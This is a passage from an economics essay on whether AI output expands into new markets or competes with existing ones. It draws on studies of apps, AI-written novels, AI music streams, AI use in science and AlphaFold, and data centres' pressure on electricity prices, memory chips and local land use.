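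Either the extra apps are worse, or people have no more time to find and try them. Demirer and colleagues can't tell which from their data. The difference matters for the frontier because better models would fix poor quality but wouldn't give people more time. If attention is the limit, a new app can gain users only by taking them from something else. Quality is probably not the whole explanation, since the AI's designs did well in the games experiment, where researchers handed each game to a customer.

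App store download counts also omit software that nobody publishes. A dentist might ask an agent to write a scheduling program for a single practice, a job too small to justify hiring a programmer. Work that AI has made newly worthwhile seems most likely to appear in this kind of software. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out companies' internal software, so flat use in the stores doesn't show that the extra code is useless.

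### Novels that people buy

Amazon received about 120,000 new e-books a month in late 2022 and about 300,000 a month in late 2025, according to NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market*. Reimers and Waldfogel collected the data. Their paper *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (2026) measures a book's use by how many people had rated it, adjusted for how long it had been on sale.

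The average new book now has fewer readers, but the average is a poor guide to what readers gain. The 500th best of 1,000 books released in a month is mediocre, while the 500th best of 3,000 is in the top sixth and can be a better book even if most of the extra books are bad. Reimers and Waldfogel found this pattern, with each month's top 100 books in a category about as widely read as before and the next thousand more widely read.

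*AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* finds that AI books have brought readers only a modest gain. An earlier version of the paper, from January 2026, estimated that AI could eventually raise the benefit readers get from the book market by a quarter to a half. The revised version also reports that more than half of the books released in 2025 contained AI text. These books had fewer readers than others, mostly because of who wrote them. Authors who had been publishing before the AI boom released more books, and their output without AI held steady.

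By that count, AI has not driven established authors out, though it may have reduced their earnings. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, ran the full text of 14,419 self-published novels through an AI detector and matched the books to daily sales on Amazon. They drew the novels at random from popular genres such as romance, crime and fantasy. Books with more than a quarter AI text made up 20 percent of the titles and 12 percent of early sales. Their share of all sales in the sample rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20 percent by mid-2026. No book came with a disclosure about AI text, so readers could not easily avoid it.

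From early 2023 to early 2026, the number of books in the sample that sold at least one copy in a quarter grew 19-fold, while revenue grew only ninefold. This comparison probably exaggerates how much authors' earnings per book fell. The sample excludes books from before 2023, so it starts with very few books, and later quarters include many older titles whose sales have faded.

A fairer comparison counts only each book's sales up to 90 days after release. On that measure, revenue per selling book fell in six of eight genres between books released in 2023 and those released in 2025. Among books with no detectable AI text, it fell in seven of eight. The exception was the genre covering fantasy, supernatural and horror novels, where AI text arrived last and was least common, and where revenue per book without it rose by 35 percent. With only eight genres, changes in taste could explain some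 of this, but the pattern fits competition from AI. Human novelists may be keeping their niche but earning less from it, which a count of their books would not show.

AI authors have reason to prefer genres that are already crowded. Reimers and Waldfogel quote a seller of AI book-writing tools that recommends romance and thrillers for their loyal readers and predictable structures. Chakrabarty and colleagues mention an author known as Coral Hart, who reportedly published more than 200 romance novels under 21 pen names in one year. The books sold about 50,000 copies in total, or about 250 each.

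This counts against the hopeful argument that growth-seekers will leave settled niches alone because new markets pay better. A settled genre has proven buyers, and anyone can learn their tastes from the bestseller list. When another novel costs almost nothing to produce, an author can write in both old and new genres. The evidence is one-sided, though, because Chakrabarty and colleagues sampled only established genres and could not have found a new one.

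Low costs also let AI producers stay in business on sales too small to support a person. Suppose readers spend $10 million a year on a small genre. If a novelist needs to earn $20,000 from each book, the genre can support at most 500 books a year. If an AI producer spends only $50 on each book, the same $10 million could cover up to 200,000. Producers with costs this low could also serve the village in the earlier example, which was too small to attract a chain.

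AI can also add variety while displacing work made without it. Reimers and Waldfogel summarize a study which found that AI tools brought more sellers and variety to a large image marketplace but sharply reduced the output of images made without AI.

### Songs that few people play

Music streaming services receive even more AI work, but their customers hardly listen to it. AppleInsider's *AI songs are flooding Apple Music but nobody is actually listening* reports Apple's figures, which Oliver Schusser, an Apple Music vice president, gave in an April 2026 interview. The French service Deezer published its own in an October press release, *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026).

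| Market | AI share of what arrives | AI share of what people use |
|---|---|---|
| Self-published genre novels | 20% of titles | 12% of early sales |
| Apple Music | More than a third of tracks | Under 0.5% of listening |
| Deezer | More than half of tracks on peak days | 1–3% of streams |

Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day. It found that up to 85 percent of the streams of such tracks in 2025 were fraudulent. If that rate still holds, non-fraudulent streams of these tracks could be as low as 0.15 to 0.45 percent of all streams, which is close to Apple's figure.

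Streaming services divide a shared pool of royalties among artists, so a fraudster who inflates a song's play count takes money from other musicians without needing any listeners. Deezer tries to prevent this by excluding manipulated streams from its payments. Most AI music on the service therefore seems to have been aimed at capturing existing royalties rather than meeting an unmet demand for songs. Honest AI musicians also draw on that pool, unless their songs attract new subscribers.

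Deezer keeps the AI tracks it detects out of its recommendations, so low listening does not prove that people dislike AI music. Spotify plans to keep AI artists out of its recommendations too, according to the entertainment newsletter The Ankler. In a blind test that Deezer commissioned in 2025, 97 percent of people failed to tell two AI songs from a real one.

Many people evidently have AI songs they didn't look for and don't know about. In Wendel (2026), *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, 74 percent of streaming users thought they had no fully AI-generated music in their playlists. But about 57 percent of the more than 53,000 people who moved to Deezer from other services in October 2026 had at least one such track. The two groups differ, and a single track was enough to count toward the 57 percent.

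If the services recommended AI songs freely, people would probably play many more of them. The services' rules limiting these recommendations close a frontier, much as a government could by refusing licences, and protect the musicians already there. But the rules are private, so a service could drop its own if it found AI songs more profitable.

### When buyers run out before ideas do

In Weitzman's model, the capacity to turn ideas into usable products limits growth. The markets for apps, books and songs suggest that demand limits it too. AI users turned many more ideas into finished products, but potential customers' time and money did not grow to match.

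The limit on people's attention is probably tightest in entertainment, where a new novel competes with every other novel for readers' free time. A cure for an untreated disease doesn't face that competition, but cures take longer to develop and test. The first products to reach the market in large numbers therefore come from fields where attention was already scarce, so the early record may make the frontier look more closed than it is.

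An expansionist agent could reach the limit sooner than today's users. A person who earns money from AI novels can spend it on rent or holidays, and may stop writing when sales fall. An agent that reinvested everything would have to find a new market for each year's earnings.

### Where AI has taken science

Research depends less on consumers' free time. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) examined 41.3 million papers from six natural sciences, published between 1980 and 2025. They trained a language model to use titles and abstracts to identify research that had used AI. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers a year than those who did not. The AI papers also received nearly twice as many citations a year as other papers, so the extra output was used, if citations count as use. The advantage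 remained when they compared scientists with similar early careers, so it may not just reflect more capable scientists adopting AI sooner.

To measure the range of topics, the researchers placed each paper in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects lie close together, then measured how wide an area a sample of papers covered. Samples of AI papers covered 4.63 percent less area than samples of other papers. AI papers were only 0.75 percent of the total, so this doesn't mean that science as a whole narrowed by that much. A much larger number of papers might also cover a wider range of topics overall, even if each sample covers a slightly narrower one.

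AI papers cluster where data are plentiful, while funding priorities and a topic's earlier impact made almost no difference. Papers that cite the same AI study cite one another 22 percent less often than papers that share a non-AI source, which makes it more likely that some researchers unknowingly repeat each other's work. Most of these data predate large language models, and Hao and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI causes the narrowing.

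*Does artificial intelligence advance science?* (2026) finds that papers using AI score higher on novelty and citations, though the results depend on how researchers use it. Each of these papers might combine ideas in an unusual way even while many of them draw on the same few rich sources of data.

AI may also be taking over some of junior scientists' work. Teams that published AI papers had an average of 1.99 junior members, compared with 2.89 in other teams, while the difference in the number of established scientists was much smaller. Juniors do most of the technical work, such as analysing data, and AI does this kind of work well. But projects that suit AI may have needed fewer people anyway, and juniors who used AI were more likely to later lead their own research.

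### Neglected proteins

The best evidence that AI opens new areas of work comes from AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Determining one structure by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more, so most proteins had no known structure. In July 2021, researchers gained access to hundreds of thousands of structures predicted by AlphaFold2.

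Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, studied about 570,000 well-catalogued proteins. Experimenters had already solved the structures of about 8 percent. AlphaFold's predictions added little for these proteins, so they served as a comparison group. Basic research on the other proteins rose by 15 to 40 percent relative to this group. The new papers were also much more likely to cite AlphaFold, which suggests that its predictions made the research feasible or at least more attractive.

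The new knowledge has not yet created a new market. Hill and Stein found no increase in early-stage drug research on these proteins over three years, although the estimates are imprecise and companies keep some experiments secret. They suggest that more basic research has to come first. Laboratory work, rather than attention, is in short supply, and more predictions alone will not fix that.

AlphaFold2 seems to have drawn some experiments toward proteins whose structures were already known. *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) compared proteins that AlphaFold2 predicts with high confidence with those it predicts poorly. For a protein with full high-confidence coverage, the number of experimental structures that laboratories deposited in the public archive rose by 41 percent. But the increase came from further work on proteins already in the archive. The number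 of first structures of unsolved proteins did not increase, and these were more often of close relatives of solved proteins.

Hill and Stein report that the total number of experimental structures hardly changed. The two studies' results are compatible if laboratories shifted effort from poorly predicted proteins to well-predicted ones. The studies also measure different things, since a biologist can use a predicted structure to study a neglected protein's function without ever determining its structure in the laboratory. Research on function could therefore expand to more neglected proteins while experiments on structure shift towards what is already known.

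*AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (2026) disagrees more sharply. It tracks 245,396 experimental structures from the same archive and finds that a long decline in the study of novel proteins stopped after the release of AlphaFold2, especially among studies that cite the system. The halt is weaker evidence of cause than a comparison between proteins, because something else may have changed at the same time. Coincidence is less likely because the pattern is stronger among studies that cite AlphaFold2, but the dispute remains open.

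If Mohnen and Gans are right, AI could open new areas of research once and then make it harder to open more. AlphaFold2 learned largely from protein structures that laboratories had already determined, and its successors will learn from those that laboratories determine next. Since its release, structures from new protein families and structures with novel folds have become less common, so its successors may have less to learn from in the least explored areas. Bazzichi and colleagues predict a similar retreat to safer research at high levels of automation, but they attribute it to competition rather than data. An expansionist agent could pay for the missing experiments itself, but rivals could train on the results for free if it put them in the public archive, and other researchers could not build on them if it kept them secret.

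## Power, chips and land: inputs that new and old activities share

An AI firm that doesn't compete for a bakery's customers can still harm the bakery by driving up the price of electricity, which both buy. Competition for chips, water and building land can have the same effect, so new markets can add to the pressure on niches people already occupy instead of relieving it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a region's power stations can supply 1,000 megawatts, and that households and existing businesses use all of it at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A new data centre needs 50 megawatts and can profitably pay up to 50 cents. Nobody can build another power station in time, so the price has to rise until existing users cut their use by 5 percent. Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, cite estimates that a 10 percent price increase reduces electricity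 use by only about 1 percent in the short run. At that rate, the price has to reach 16.7 cents, and existing users' total bill rises 59 percent even though they use less electricity. A second data centre of the same size would push the price to almost 29 cents.

Crampes and Estache (2026), in *On the predictability of the effects of data centers electricity demand shocks*, reach the same result in a general model. While capacity is fixed, a newcomer's demand makes existing users pay more and consume less. If the newcomer values even its last unit of electricity more than existing users value their first, total benefit is highest when the newcomer gets all the electricity. An open auction would produce that outcome, although Crampes and Estache reject it as extremely unfair.

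Once there is time to build more power capacity, existing users in the model return to their old price and consumption, provided the data centre pays for the capacity it needs. This assumes that each additional power station costs the same as the last. The recovery also takes time, because companies can build a data centre in about two years, while expanding the grid can take two to four times as long. A regulator with strong bargaining power could leave existing users better off than before the data centre arrived, while one with none could leave them with barely enough benefit to accept the deal.

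### The size of the new demand

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023, according to an October 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, and the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold.

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the Amazon and Anthropic site in New Carlisle first in November, at about 1,037 megawatts, followed by Colossus 2 at 946. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028. The data center figures cover computing hardware but not its cooling, and about a fifth of such estimates are off by more than a factor of 1.4.

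Data centres of all kinds used about 4.5 percent of US electricity in 2024. Watten and colleagues cite a projection of 9 to 17 percent by 2030.

### Household electricity bills

Kay, Reaser and Taylor (2026), in *Processing Power*, modelled 23 regional markets hour by hour. They estimate that data centres had raised US wholesale electricity prices by 6.9 percent nationally by 2025, and by 15 percent in northern Virginia. They project that the national effect will reach 12.3 percent by 2028. About half of the extra money paid to generators goes to plants that would have run anyway.

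Studies disagree about whether data centers raise or lower household power prices. Watten and colleagues mostly work at the Electric Power Research Institute, which utilities largely fund. *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports an MIT study, and *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes one from Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania. *Rising Electricity Rates* (NCEA) summarizes a University of Southern California study for an institute that blames wind and solar power for higher rates.

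| Study | Years | Estimated effect on household prices |
|---|---|---|
| Watten and colleagues | 2019–2024 | 6% lower |
| MIT, reported by EconoTimes | 2010–2024 | 2.1% higher |
| Harvard and Pennsylvania, reported by Nordqvist | 2020–2025 | $1.70 per megawatt-hour higher, or about 1% of the 2026 price |
| USC, reported by NCEA | 2015–2025 | 0.62% higher for each doubling of a utility's data-centre capacity |

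A large new customer can lower everyone's bill because much of the cost of electricity is fixed. Suppose a utility spends $100 million a year on wires and power stations and sells a billion kilowatt-hours. Each kilowatt-hour costs 10 cents for equipment and 5 cents for fuel. A data centre then buys another 100 million kilowatt-hours a year. Even if the fuel cost rises to 5.5 cents, the equipment cost falls to 9.1 cents, so the total drops from 15 cents to 14.6. But if serving the data centre takes another $30 million of equipment a year, and all customers share the cost, the total rises to 17.3 cents.

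Which case applies depends on how much spare capacity the grid has. Watten and colleagues studied years when it usually had some, and they warn that supply constraints could reverse their result. Their method is also open to question. Data centres may choose states where electricity is getting cheaper anyway, so they predicted data centre locations from the length of highway that a 1947 federal plan assigned to each state. But states with long highways differ in other ways, and some are large, windy plains states where new wind farms may have held prices down.

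The other studies disagree about who pays. The MIT researchers found a 5.6 percent increase at investor-owned utilities and none at cooperatives. The USC researchers found no significant effect at investor-owned utilities and traced the increase to cooperatives and municipal utilities. In the Harvard and Pennsylvania study, industrial customers paid $5.40 more per megawatt-hour, about three times the increase for households. Prices rose with data centres that rent space to other companies, but not discernibly with those of the largest technology firms.

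All of these effects are small next to the general rise in electricity prices. The Harvard and Pennsylvania researchers attribute about 4 percent of the household increase to data centres. In *Are Data Centers Raising New Jersey's Electric Bills?*, Tuvel (2026) answers "mostly not yet".

The spare capacity is running out in some places. *Do Data Centers Increase Or Decrease Your Electric Bill?* (computeheatrate) reports that PJM, the largest US wholesale electricity market, fell 6,623 megawatts short of its reliability target. The price PJM pays power stations to be available hit its cap of $333 per megawatt per day in consecutive auctions. A household that uses 3 kilowatts at peak times would pay about a dollar a day for this capacity if its utility passed on the full cost. Goldman Sachs projected that the AI buildout would raise US electricity costs by 6 percent between 2026 and 2027 and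 another 3 percent by 2028, according to Fortune (2026).

The effect on the overall cost of living would still be modest. Kay, Kilian and Taylor (2026), in *Data Center Boom Expected to Raise Electricity Component of PCE Inflation*, expect data centres to add 0.04 to 0.13 percentage points to US inflation in 2030. But a study reported in CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income* found that poorer rural households bore a disproportionate share of the costs.

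### Memory chips and the price of a phone

The shared-input problem is much clearer in memory chips than in electricity. Worldwide revenue from DRAM, the working memory in phones, computers and AI servers, rose 369 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Shipments grew only about 4 percent, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year*. The average price for the same amount of memory was therefore about four and a half times what it had been a year earlier, though part of the increase may reflect a shift towards more expensive types.

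Phone makers responded much as households did in the worked example. Phone shipments fell 20 percent over the same period, to the lowest third-quarter level since 2012, according to Rojas (2026), in *Memory chip costs drive smartphone shipments to 14-year low*. Only Apple and Samsung gained market share. The market research firm IDC expects shipments to fall to 953 million in 2027, about a quarter fewer than in 2025, according to Gangwar (2026), in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*. IDC expects the average price to rise 16.5 percent that year, to $682. Some of that rise could come from cheap phones disappearing from the market, which would hurt poor buyers more than the average suggests.

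AI orders now take about half of the world's memory capacity, and IDC expects the shortage to last until late 2028, according to *Your Next Phone Could Cost 30% More as AI's Memory Hunger Squeezes* (Faisal, 2026). IDC also forecasts that personal computer sales in 2027 will be the lowest since 2005.

The contrast with electricity comes partly from how each product is sold. Memory makers can sell to the highest bidder anywhere in the world, and new factories take years to build. AI companies were therefore able to shrink the phone business by outbidding it for memory, without entering it. Regulators oversee household electricity prices, which depend partly on average costs. In a shortage, pricing rules like these may protect settled activities better than new markets do.

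### What the ballot measures closed

Voters in some American towns have tried to keep data centres out. On November 3, 2026, there were 41 local measures on data centres in 10 states, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Voters chose restrictions or bans in all but one contest (Trapnell, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, 2026). Ohio had 21 of the measures. Four communities there banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, about a fortieth of the power of the New Carlisle site, and five others banned all data centres. Voters' complaints included the use of electricity, water and land, and the noise of cooling systems.

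Some of the votes have little legal force. *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers* (Byrne, 2026) reported in September that 38 measures were planned for the year, nine of them advisory. The rest included temporary moratoriums, zoning decisions and approvals of single projects. More votes follow in December. *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026) describes a proposed 180-day moratorium in Hollis, Maine, that would apply to data centres as small as 2,500 square feet, about the size of a large house.

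A month after the November vote, it is too early to know whether developers will build elsewhere. Most of the bans cover a single town, so a developer can look for a site in the next county. A statewide ban would be harder to avoid, and 71 percent of Ohioans in an October poll favoured a temporary one.

A local ban can protect a town's land and water, but it does little to hold down the town's electricity prices. Kay, Reaser and Taylor find that trade in electricity spreads the price increases to regions with few data centres. A ban also doesn't stop AI firms elsewhere from competing for the town's customers. To protect settled niches, government limits have to cover the whole market for whichever input is scarce.

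### Adding supply

Data-centre companies can protect other users by paying for new supply. According to NCEA, they can either pay the utility the full cost of serving the site or build a private grid with no connection to the public one. Companies are pursuing both. HEC Paris reports that in July 2026 the White House expanded a voluntary pledge under which large operators are expected to fund the power stations and grid equipment their projects require. The pledge covers utilities that deliver 80 percent of the electricity sold to US homes and businesses, but because it is voluntary, it may be hard to enforce once a shortage makes it expensive to keep.

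Money doesn't remove the delay. *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States* (2026) compares US counties from 2010 to 2024 and finds a lag in grid construction three years after a county's first data centre opens.

A private power station in a remote desert avoids some of the conflict over land and local power lines. But its owner still needs turbines, transformers and electricians, which Kay, Kilian and Taylor list, along with other skilled labour, among the obstacles to rapid expansion. AI companies and towns may therefore compete for transformers even when they don't compete for electricity. A town that needs a transformer after a storm may find that an AI company has bought the factory's output for the next two years.

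Orbital data centres would run on sunlight that nobody else needs. In November 2025 the start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying a single Nvidia H100 chip, and Google announced plans to launch two prototype satellites by early 2027. A one-gigawatt commercial site would need about 3 square kilometres of solar panels if they turned a quarter of the sunlight into electricity. With no air or water to carry heat away, the site would have to radiate it into space. Each square metre of a flat radiator at 27 degrees Celsius gives off at most about 920 watts from its two sides combined, so the site would need more than a square kilometre of radiators. Radiation in space also damages chips, and technicians could not easily replace those that failed.

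Launch prices largely determine whether data centres in orbit could be profitable. Google calculated in 2025 that launching and running computers in orbit could cost about as much as the energy for a comparable site on Earth if launches fell to $200 a kilogram, which it thought possible by the mid-2030s. If a gigawatt site weighed 10,000 tonnes, or 10 kilograms per kilowatt, launching it would cost $2 billion at that price and $20 billion at $2,000 a kilogram, which is closer to recent prices. The satellites would use the same memory chips as data centres on the ground, so moving data centres to orbit would not make phones cheaper.

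### How long the growth can last

In a study that Google DeepMind commissioned, Epoch AI extrapolated trends in computing, power and data through 2030 and judged that developers could probably overcome the bottlenecks it examined. Supplying enough power would still be hard. Epoch AI projected in 2025 that the largest AI supercomputer of 2030 would need 9 gigawatts, four times the planned size of the Fairwater site in 2028. Developers might have to spread such a system over several sites.

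Growth at the present rate can't last much beyond that. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts AI's current power use at tens of gigawatts. If AI uses 30 gigawatts now, computing capacity keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, and each unit of computing takes 30 percent less power every year, then in roughly eight years AI will need as much electricity as the whole world uses today, about 3,500 gigawatts. Forecasters of power demand expect far slower growth. Kay, Kilian and Taylor cite a BloombergNEF projection that data centres' demand will double from 40 to 80 gigawatts by 2031, or about 15 percent a year. Computing capacity could keep growing 2.6-fold a year within that projection only if computers more than doubled their work per watt every year, or if AI took over much of the power that other computing now uses. More probably, computing capacity will grow more slowly than it does now, or power demand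 will exceed the projection.

Money may run short before electricity does. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected that in the third quarter, capital spending at five large technology companies would exceed the cash from their operations. After that, the companies would have to borrow, raise money from investors or spend their reserves, and they could keep doing so only while lenders and investors expected AI to be profitable.

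Most limits on equipment are temporary. According to Epoch AI, the bottlenecks in AI chip production in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processors into one unit. Manufacturers can build more plants for both, and utilities can add power lines and power stations. Good building land near a city and fresh water in a dry region are harder to increase, and voters can keep a site closed indefinitely.

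A temporary limit can keep coming back if demand has no ceiling. Suppose the region with 1,000 megawatts described earlier adds 100 megawatts a year while its data centres' demand doubles annually from 50. The shortage disappears after one year and is still absent after two. After three years the data centres need 400 megawatts but the region has added only 300, so the shortage is 100 megawatts, twice what it was at the start. A year later it is 400 megawatts. If the buyer had been a bounded agent that stopped at 100 megawatts, the first year's construction would have ended the shortage permanently.
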